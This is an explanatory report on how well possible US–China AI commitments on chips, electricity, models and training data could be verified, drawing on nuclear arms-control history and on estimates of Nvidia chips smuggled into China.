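# How well US–China AI commitments on chips, electricity, data and models can be verified

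## What a US–China AI bargain would trade and how a promise is checked

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and each holds assets that the other lacks or wants to see limited. In a bargain, they might trade American chips for Chinese limits on computing, for example. Such a bargain depends partly on verification, which is how one state judges whether another is keeping its commitments. Most of the vocabulary of verification comes from nuclear arms control, where Washington and Moscow have had to check each other's promises since the 1970s.

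### What each side has to offer

The American lead is widest in compute, the computing capacity of chips specialized for AI. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, reports that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much compute in 2026 as its American rival Nvidia. Washington also decides who may buy Nvidia's chips. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* recounts that in December 2025 the Trump administration announced it would approve sales to China of the H200, the most powerful AI chip it had ever cleared for that market. American companies have also developed every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capability index since 2023, with Chinese models trailing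 by seven months on average.

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) criticizes the American debate for looking mainly at semiconductors, frontier models and cloud services, but some of China's strengths lie elsewhere. China leads in energy infrastructure and installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as summarized in The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Its companies also release strong open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined one from the Beijing company Z.ai. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026, and roughly level with an OpenAI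 model from the previous December. A month later Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a public ranking of text models while costing 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The American lead in models may therefore give Washington less bargaining power each year. The lead in chips looks more durable, because Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese-made memory.

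In an offset, a state makes a concession on one asset in return for a concession on a different one. For example, after China cut off exports of rare-earth minerals and magnets to the United States, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Washington had to let Nvidia resume selling chips to China to restart those exports, according to SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry. Both sides were trading goods, so buyers in each country knew whether the shipments had arrived, and neither government needed satellites to check. If China instead agreed to limit its own computing in return for chips, it could still count the chips it received, but the United States would have to verify the limits at data centers all over China.

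### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting evidence about what the other side is doing. Verification means judging from that evidence whether it is keeping a commitment, and the Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* places that judgment at the political level. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a study for the US Congress, divides the process into five parts. Treaty language defines which forces and activities comply. Monitoring systems gather data, and analysts sort the data and try to reconcile conflicting reports. Political leaders then decide whether there has been a violation and, if so, how to respond, from raising the matter privately to leaving the treaty. Woolf calls verification "almost always a matter of judgment" because some ambiguity usually remains after the analysis.

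The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow did not set up an independent body to judge compliance. Each government judged for itself and took complaints to a joint commission. Podvig and Woolf (2019) found in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that the outcome of the disputes they studied often depended on whether both governments still wanted the treaty. Under a US–China agreement on the same pattern, each government would also judge compliance for itself, and the two might disagree even about the same satellite image.

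No treaty is perfectly verifiable, so governments settled on a lower standard. In the 1970s American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. The Reagan administration also wanted to catch smaller violations, because unanswered cheating was politically damaging even when it had no military effect. Woolf notes that the two standards were much alike as presented in Senate testimony.

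The evidence comes from national technical means and cooperative access. National technical means are the satellites, sensors and other intelligence that a state uses without the other side's permission, most of which it would run even without a treaty. Cooperative access covers inspections, records and devices that the monitored side must agree to, such as a visit to a missile base or a sensor at a factory gate. It exists only under an agreement and can end with it.

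Both routes have counterparts in AI. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods for finding forbidden data centers or forbidden training runs (the computation that produces or improves a model). Five need little or no permission: satellite and infrared imagery, whistleblowers, measurements of power use, customs records and financial intelligence. The other five require cooperation. Three are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers, and two rely on chips that report their own location or signal a forbidden use. The first five are coarser. To avoid detection, a state might put a data center underground, pump its heat into a lake or spread the chips over many small sites.

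### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ so much in power that a plain count of them says little. The usual common unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, named after an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines it by the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform, 8-bit being a low-precision number format common in AI:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations of an H100)

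Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them equal 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs roughly half as many as an H100, so two of them equal about one H100e. Huawei's expected output of 1.5 million chips in 2026 is about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million by count but about 4% by compute, which Epoch AI puts at 880,000 H100e for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia.

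The H100e unit reflects a chip's rated performance and leaves out memory, the links between chips and the quality of the software. Huawei's software is less mature, so its chips probably deliver less in practice than their H100e figure suggests. Equal ceilings in H100e would therefore not give the two countries equal computing power. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, which a ceiling on the chips they own would not cover.

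### Three kinds of promise

How hard a commitment is to check depends at least as much on what a state has promised to do with an asset as on the asset itself.

A promise to deliver something is the easiest kind to check, because the recipient can inspect what arrives. This is true of software as well as hardware. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from a public site, ran them on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to confirm that its setup was sound. China did not have to admit inspectors. However, the recipient cannot tell from a delivery whether the sender has kept something better at home.

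When a state promises to disclose information, the other side checks what it provides against its own evidence. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of their weapons and where they kept them. Each could then send inspectors at short notice to a random missile to confirm that it carried no more warheads than listed. Such checks catch false entries more readily than missing ones. Data on Chinese computing can also have missing entries, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the figures as a lower bound because they include only confirmed systems in an opaque industry. Accurate figures can also mislead if they are reported selectively. DeepSeek's own benchmark results put its V4 Pro model level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's tests, some of them on unpublished problems, put it about eight months behind. A company advertising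 a model has reason to overstate its performance, while a state declaring its compute under a ceiling would have reason to understate it, so the checker has to know which incentive applies.

One violation is enough to show that a country has broken a promise not to do something, but inspections can show that it has kept the promise only if they cover every place where a violation could occur. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the example of a ban on large training runs. Switching off every AI chip would ensure compliance but would also stop all the useful work those chips do, so the practical task is to let permitted work continue while showing that none of it is a large training run. Inspectors might ignore data centers with too few chips to matter, but developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, and a group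 of exempt centers might eventually be able to carry out a banned run together. When the Secretary of State reports to Congress on whether an arms control proposal is verifiable, a US statute published on govinfo requires the Secretary to assume that the other side could use any form of concealment that the agreement does not expressly prohibit.

The same asset can thus be easy to verify under one promise and very hard under another.

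| Asset | Promise to deliver | Promise to disclose | Promise to refrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The buyer counts and tests them | The other side compares the declared stock with trade records and imagery | The other side must rule out hidden chips anywhere in the country |
| Electricity | The customer reads a meter | The other side compares declared use with heat and grid data | The other side must rule out an unreported supply to a data center |
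| Models | The recipient runs the model | The other side repeats the developer's tests | The other side must rule out a secret training run |
| Training data | The recipient opens the files | Auditors trace the declared sources | The other side must rule out any use of a forbidden source |

### Five questions for every case

Chips, power, data and models leave very different traces, so a comparison needs the same questions each time.

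1. What do the parties count? The 2002 Moscow Treaty capped deployed strategic warheads at 2,200 on each side, but contained no agreed definition of the warheads it limited. Each government declared its own number, and neither could confirm the other's. An AI agreement could count chips, H100e, megawatts or the operations in a training run, and each choice leaves different gaps.

2. Who can see it without permission? If national technical means suffice, the check survives a quarrel. If it needs cooperative access, the monitored side can end it.

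3. How large is the error? Estimators often give a 90% interval, the range they think 90% likely to contain the true value. What matters is its width relative to the commitment. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals, Huawei's output in 2026 reaches only 6% of Nvidia's, so the uncertainty does not disturb the conclusion that Nvidia is far ahead. The same uncertainty could swamp a ceiling that China might break by a tenth.

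4. How soon would a breach show? The nuclear standard was detection in time to respond. In AI that time may be short. If the leading Chinese models are on average seven months behind the American ones, a violation that takes a year to surface could outlast the whole lead it was meant to protect.

5. What else does the check reveal? An inspection that confirms the size of a data center may also expose secrets that the agreement does not cover, and a state may refuse a good check for that reason.

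### The claim that only the monitorable can be traded

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that checking matters so much between rivals because a state that holds back while the other secretly does not ends up at a strategic disadvantage. Wasil and colleagues conclude that nations may be much more likely to agree on rules they can reliably verify. A stricter version of this claim is that states can trade only what both can monitor.

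If the strict version is right, bargains over AI will favor hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the main reasons. Large-scale AI needs great numbers of chips in big buildings, which outsiders can detect and measure, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to see. A focus on hardware would put the strongest American asset at the center of any deal and leave out much of what happens in software. But the board's evidence doesn't all favor hardware. It lists the origin of training data and compliance with safety procedures among the things outsiders could verify now or soon. Experts also disagree about whether chips could prove to a rival state how their owner is using them, with estimates ranging from two years of work and tens of millions of dollars to it being impossible.

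History also provides some evidence against the strict version. A 2009 article on treaty verification in The Foreign Service Journal advises American officials to admit when they cannot verify an agreement effectively, but says the United States may still pursue the agreement if it serves the national interest. The Moscow Treaty was such an agreement and had no verification provisions. Woolf records that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate none were necessary, because the treaty only wrote down reductions that both governments had already announced and neither had an interest in evading it. The treaty refutes the claim as a universal rule, but it is weak evidence about offsets, in which each side gives up something it would rather keep and so has a reason to cheat. A stronger counterexample would be an exchange of real concessions between rivals that went ahead even though one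 of them could not check what it was getting.

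## How the 1963 test ban and SALT I were limited to what could be detected from outside

The 1963 test ban and SALT I, signed in 1972, mostly limited activities that Washington and Moscow could each detect from outside the other's territory. They left unrestricted much that only inspectors could have checked. Later treaties went further because both governments let inspectors in.

### Three inspections or seven

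In the summer of 1958, scientists from the Eastern and Western blocs met in Geneva to study whether anyone could police a nuclear test ban. According to *Nuclear Test Bans*, a National Academies history of the negotiations, they concluded that a worldwide network of 160 to 170 land stations and ten ships, backed by on-site inspections, could detect and identify explosions as small as one to five kilotons.

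Underground tests were the hardest to verify, because seismograph readings did not always distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, scientists estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on the continents would look just like a deep five-kiloton test. American studies soon suggested that exploding a bomb in a huge underground cavity would make its seismic signal at least 100 times weaker. Soviet delegates dismissed this as an attempt to prevent agreement, while American opponents of a ban took it as proof that nobody could verify one.

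Because the instruments left doubt, the two sides argued about how many suspicious tremors inspectors could investigate on site. In 1961 the United States wanted 12 to 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept three. By early 1963 the United States had come down to seven, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering two or three. The Soviet Union also offered to host three automatic seismic stations, but the United States wanted eight to ten.

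A simple calculation shows how much seven inspections would have improved on three. Suppose 50 tremors in the Soviet Union went unidentified in a year, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. With three inspections, they would have a 28% chance of visiting at least one of the tests. With seven, the chance would be 55%. If only one of the 50 was a test, the chances would fall to 6% and 14%. More inspections help, but there is no particular number at which a ban becomes safe.

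In her history of nuclear verification, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher argued that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions, but that politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate (summarized in Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Whether verification is adequate is therefore a political judgment, and opponents of a treaty can use real uncertainty to keep raising the standard. In the dispute over whether a nuclear test could be hidden in an underground cavity, opponents assumed the geology and engineering most favorable to a cheater, while supporters stressed how hard such a test would be to carry out and how much a cheater would lose if caught.

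The negotiating record supports Gallagher's account. Some participants thought five inspections was the obvious compromise, but neither leader felt secure enough at home to propose it. President Kennedy faced opposition from the military, the weapons laboratories and Congress. Khrushchev told Western visitors that he had used up his credit with his colleagues by agreeing to three. Even agreement on five might not have led to a treaty, because the two sides had not settled how inspectors would work once they arrived.

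On July 2, 1963, Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections, saying that the West would use them for espionage, and proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Talks opened on July 15 and produced the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days. It contained no special verification provisions, because both governments thought their national technical means sufficient. The treaty permitted underground tests as long as the radioactive debris stayed within the testing country's borders. Verification was one reason for this exception, and the American military also strongly preferred a treaty that let underground testing continue.

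### SALT I counted launchers

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) between the United States and the Soviet Union ended in May 1972 with a treaty on missile defenses and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. The agreement's text, reproduced in the National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement*, barred both countries from starting to build fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after July 1, 1972. A launcher is the silo or submarine tube that fires a missile. Silos are large, stay in one place and take a long time to build, so satellites could count them. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors or deliberately hide anything from them.

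The agreement froze ICBMs at the number that existed or were under construction, without stating a total. To go above its starting number of submarine tubes, a country had to retire one older launcher for each tube it added. The silo figures below come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, and the submarine figures come from the agreement's protocol.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
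|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine tubes, starting number | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine tubes, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

SALT I did not cover mobile ICBMs, which are missiles carried on trucks or trains. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) reports that the United States wanted to ban them because they were hard to verify. American negotiators dropped the demand to get the agreement signed, but declared that they would regard any deployment of mobile ICBMs as inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

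SALT I also set no limit on warheads. Early missiles carried one each, but in 1968 the United States began testing multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let a single missile send warheads to several targets. Satellites could see a silo but could not count the warheads on the missile inside. A White House letter of June 1972, cited in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), attributed about 5,900 warheads to 1,710 American missiles, or roughly 3.5 each. In 1970 the United States had planned for more than 7,000 warheads by 1976, or over four for each of those missiles.

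The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and added about 500 ICBM warheads a year. This averaged one more warhead per silo roughly every three years, without breaking the agreement. Some American intelligence projections reached 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, or almost nine per silo. Gerard Smith, who headed the US arms control agency, had warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons out would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels."

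SALT I did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and the difficulty of seeing them was only part of the reason. In a State Department memorandum, *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, Spiers (1970) agreed that only highly intrusive inspections could verify a ban on deploying MIRVs, and that Moscow would almost certainly refuse them. Spiers recommended banning flight tests instead, which the United States could monitor from outside. Without such tests, a country could not be confident that a new MIRV system would work. The Defense Department objected that Soviet testing might already have gone too far for a test ban to be effective. The Soviet Union also had reason to refuse one, because the United States had already done enough testing to deploy its own MIRVs.

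President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had rejected a complete ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*. Kieninger finds that they were counting on MIRVs to restore American superiority and misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would catch up. So the limits of satellite monitoring explain why SALT I counted launchers, but they do not fully explain why it left MIRVs unrestricted. Both sides could have monitored one available limit on MIRVs, but the United States was ahead and did not want it.

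### Inspections and the secrets they expose

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban weapons that satellites could not reliably track. Intermediate-range missiles were smaller than ICBMs, and their mobile launchers could move at night. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required both countries to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and inspectors from each country checked that the other complied.

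*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) traces how these inspections became acceptable. In the first round of talks (1980 to 1983), American negotiators demanded access to almost any missile-related site at any time, and Soviet officials refused. American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. In the second round, the United States asked for access to only one production facility. American engineers designed a sensor for its exit that could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles made there. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Some violations could still have escaped detection, but both governments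 judged the arrangement good enough.

START I in 1991 and New START in 2010 also provided for inspections. START I's spot checks of warheads allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to limit warheads, which SALT I had left uncounted. Whether a limit can be verified therefore depends on how much access the parties allow as well as on the weapon.

Governments seldom grant that access, and Coe and Vaynman have an explanation. Monitoring that reassures one side may expose the other to attack. They distinguish closed deals, which rely on national technical means alone, from open deals, which add cooperative access. In their model, one state might arm in secret while the other watches. A closed deal can hold only if

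δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

Here τ is the chance that the watching state detects a secret effort to arm, λ is the chance that the effort succeeds in a given period, and k is its cost. S is what the two states save together by avoiding an arms race or a war. G is how much better off the cheater would be after arming successfully than after being caught and punished, and δ discounts future gains. The left-hand side is the reward that a cheater puts at risk, and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. If a state can arm quickly or would gain a lot from it, τ has to be high. A ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of 100 weapons, because a few hidden bombs matter more when the other side has none.

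Inspections raise τ, but the watching state may also learn something from them that is useful in a war. An open deal therefore needs a minimum level of access to deter cheating, and a maximum beyond which the watching state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. When the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible. If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, some level of access would always support a deal, however great the temptation to cheat.

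Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's starkest example. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at presidential palaces and at one particular office. That office both hid weapons programs and guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow the regime, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

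Coe and Vaynman disagree with Gallagher and others who treat domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control. They argue that if inspections carried no security risk, each government could accept as many as the other side's hawks demanded. The test ban negotiations only partly support this view. Khrushchev did cite espionage, but he had earlier accepted three inspections a year, and it is hard to see what two more would have revealed. Fear of spying explains why Moscow resisted inspections at all, but domestic politics better explains why Moscow stayed at three and Washington at seven.

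Governments also signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection regime, without a reliable way to check compliance. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may hold unrelated trade secrets. Daley notes that later talks on verification also failed because of disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program. The convention shows that rivals can agree to something they cannot monitor, but it is a poor model for an offset. Both sides renounced the same kind of weapon. Neither gave up a different asset in return for the other's promise, and a state that had done so in return for the Soviet promise would have been cheated.

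### Telling military from civilian uses

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use two variables to explain why some technologies are easier to control than others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert a civilian version to military use. The parties need more monitoring when distinguishability is low. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, inspectors are likely to see secrets unrelated to the agreement. They coded 24 weapons technologies on these variables, and some changed position over time.

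| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships, aircraft, armored vehicles: agreements that rely on national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Production of nuclear fuel: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970: almost no agreements |

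They use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement they find covering such a technology. Attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly between 1978 and 1989, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that inspections might reveal too much about American military and civilian activities in space.

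A nuclear energy program is just as hard to distinguish from a weapons program in its early stages, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. Yet many states accept international inspectors at their nuclear plants. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the narrow use of nuclear technology, which means that a visitor to an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks, aircraft or other industries.

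The two papers explain the success of SALT I differently. An American proposal to freeze missile numbers had failed in 1964, partly because Moscow rejected inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the later agreement. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American intelligence had found the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, but could not easily distinguish them from the missile program, which used the same rockets and launch sites. By the early 1970s ICBMs stood in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known centers. Better satellites and this clearer distinction probably both helped, since counting over 1,600 silos still required good coverage of the country. Sharper images are of little use for verifying AI commitments if permitted and forbidden activities look the same.

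### Chips, electricity, models and data

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone. Telling a military system from a civilian one would require access to its inner workings, and states will fear what else that access would reveal. Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules on how states use AI rather than limits on what they possess, because others can observe the effects of its use.

Vaynman and Volpe's data set leaves out most of what a US–China bargain would trade, including components such as microprocessors, enabling technologies such as electricity, and the means of production. They expect most of these to count as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. Applying their criteria to chips, electricity, data and models gives the same result.

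| Asset | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Integration | What outsiders can still observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | No, the same chip can serve either | High | Shipments and large data centers |
| Electricity | No | Very high | Power plants, lines and waste heat |
| Models | Seldom, unless they see the model in use | High and growing | Published models and their answers |
| Training data | Seldom | High | Very little without the developer's files |

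All four assets fall in the dead zone, although a large data center is far easier to find than a copied file. The two variables don't capture this difference because they concern the line between military and civilian use, which an agreement on computing need not draw. Coe and Vaynman note in a footnote that, in the 1920s and 1930s, a ban on all motor vehicles would have been easier to check than limits on military ones alone, but would have badly hurt the civilian economy. Similarly, under a ceiling on all of China's AI chips, American monitors would have to find and count the chips but would not need to know what each one was used for. China, however, would give up commercial as well as military computing, and could demand more in return.

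Chips are also harder to limit than missile silos. A truck can move them to another building, so they are more like the mobile missiles that SALT I left out. The number of chips may also become a poor measure of capability, as the number of launchers did when each missile came to carry several warheads. Developers can get more out of the same chips by improving their software, which requires no flight test that a rival could watch.

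The risk of exposing secrets also varies. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky at sites owned by civilian companies with no role in national security. Some data centers fit that description, but Daley, who applies these arguments to a limit on large training runs, notes that one cluster of chips may serve commercial, intelligence and military customers. Measuring one quantity at a site's boundary and nothing inside, as with the sensor at the Soviet missile plant, would partly address this problem. A power meter does roughly this for a data center, recording how much electricity the site draws while revealing much less about the work its computers do. This approach does not work for models and training data when the check requires the files themselves, because inspectors who copy a model's weights to examine them then have the model.

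## Nvidia chips smuggled into China and the attempt to track them

American export controls are the best available test of how well anyone can count AI chips that others are trying to hide. The US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2025. Smugglers responded by buying Nvidia chips through companies in other countries, often in Southeast Asia, and shipping them on to China.

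China never promised to stop this trade, and Chinese law does not forbid selling the chips, so the smuggling breaks American law but no Chinese commitment. Measuring the scale of the smuggling requires estimating how many undeclared chips China holds, and verifying a limit on Chinese computing would require the same estimate.

### Two ways to count smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all AI compute in the country. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain outside China and reach a buyer inside the country, so Epoch AI estimated both how many chips were diverted and how many reached buyers.

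The count of diverted chips starts with twelve cases from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. The smallest is a college student with six chips, and the largest involves about 80,000. Epoch AI left out attempts that it knew had failed. The twelve cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI then corrects for chips that never arrived, for false or exaggerated reports and for smuggling that nobody noticed:

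smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China × accuracy of the reports ÷ share of smuggling detected

Middle values give a rough version of Epoch AI's estimate. It is unclear how many of the chips in the two largest cases reached China, and taking the midpoint of Epoch AI's range for each reduces the 282,000 H100e to about 190,000. Epoch AI assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which leaves about 150,000. If investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is four times as large, or about 600,000. Epoch AI ran the calculation many times with randomly drawn values (Monte Carlo simulation) and got a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

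Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI chose a median of 25% and a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, though a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. In the rough calculation above, a rate of 80% gives a total of 190,000 H100e, and 10% gives 1.5 million. The median draws on studies of other crimes, in which authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch AI argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trade because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is plausible for large operations that keep accounts, but less convincing for the many small sellers.

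For the resale count, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells in a year. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips online and spoke to 25 of them, and The New York Times found nearly 100 stores and spoke to 11. Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, each usually handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. For the months in 2025 when Washington banned Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, it allowed for much larger sellers, because the Financial Times had reported that one seller handled almost $400 million of chips. It then scaled up the result, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. This gave a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

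Epoch AI averaged the two results, giving more weight to the diversion count because indictments often state specific quantities. Averaging made the final interval narrower than either original, which is justified only to the extent that the two counts have different errors. But the counts share some evidence. Five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, and the chips that the Financial Times found on sale may include some from the largest diversion case. The published interval is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

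### How far the estimates agree

Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* started from that figure and added an estimate for 2025. The table gives the three estimates in H100e, with 90% intervals in brackets.

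| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

Each central estimate falls within the others' intervals, but this is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure directly and Epoch AI based its resale count on the CNAS method.

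The estimates differ more in computing power than in the number of chips. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half of the smuggled chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the most powerful at the time, while ChinaTalk assumed a larger share of older chips. The B200, a Blackwell chip, has about 2.5 times the performance of the older H100. Even an exact count of smuggled chips would therefore leave considerable doubt about their total computing power.

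Because of these errors, Washington could not tell from the estimates whether China was complying with a ceiling of, say, 2 million H100e. Going by ChinaTalk's central figures, China had about 1.4 million H100e at the end of 2025 from legal imports and its own factories. Adding Epoch AI's low figure for smuggling brings the total to about 1.7 million, and adding the high figure brings it to about 3 million.

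### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Two cases make up almost 90% of the compute on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, and no court has established how many chips reached China in either.

The larger case concerns the American server maker Supermicro. The Justice Department indicted several of its employees and arrested an executive. Prosecutors allege that the employees sent $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company, which passed them on to China. Epoch AI puts the shipments at about 141,000 H100 equivalents. In the indictment, prosecutors specify only $510 million of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025, but they also allege that the front company could not have stored or used the servers it was buying and that most of them went to China. Epoch AI therefore estimates that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers reached China.

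Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but that Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or about 111,000 H100 equivalents. Comparing deliveries with a count of stock is a standard way to look for missing goods, and it is possible here because Nvidia has records of what it sold. But the comparison cannot show where the missing chips are. Some may have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not count. Epoch AI considers it possible that anywhere from none to all of them reached China.

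The estimates also depend on when such cases become public. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro allegations appeared. Commerce had put shipments to the front company on hold long before the public learned of the case, so officials can know about a diversion well before outside analysts do. Other investigations may be in progress now. Estimates of recent smuggling will therefore tend to change later, which is a problem for a treaty that needs to detect violations quickly.

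### Customs records

Trade statistics could provide a check that is independent of prosecutors and smugglers' customers. The exporting and importing countries both record traded goods, and their figures should roughly match. If China recorded far more server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded in server exports to China, smuggled chips might account for some of the difference.

A smuggler has a reason to mislabel a shipment leaving Malaysia, where an accurate label might alert the authorities, but less reason to lie to Chinese customs. Smuggling could therefore create a gap between Malaysia's export records and China's import records for servers. Nobody could convert that gap directly into a number of chips, because many servers contain no AI chips.

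A mismatch may also have innocent causes. Importing countries usually record where goods originally came from, while exporting countries may leave out goods that only pass through their ports. Customs officers in the two countries may classify the same machine differently. The comparison could help investigators decide which routes to examine, but not count the chips. It would also depend on China continuing to publish the figures, which it could easily stop doing if the United States used them to accuse it of cheating.

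Journalists could count gray-market chip sellers because the sellers advertised for customers. The Chinese government was not trying to hide them. If it wanted to conceal chips from a treaty partner, it could move them through state companies that never advertise, and most of the evidence for the resale count would disappear. The smuggling estimates may therefore understate how hard it would be to count chips that a government wants to hide.

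### Chips made in China and chips rented abroad

American sales records and customs data do not cover the chips China makes for itself. Analysts infer the number of these chips from companies' sales, stock market filings and estimates of factory capacity. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data for Huawei, estimates that Chinese companies had supplied about 904,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% interval of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for over three quarters of this, with about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the more powerful 910C. Alibaba's chip company is second, with 470,000 weaker chips equal to about 70,000 H100e.

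Part of the uncertainty comes from converting Chinese chips into H100 equivalents (H100e) using their rated rather than actual performance. Analysts can also use satellite images of a Huawei data center to estimate how many chips that building holds, but not how many the factories have produced overall.

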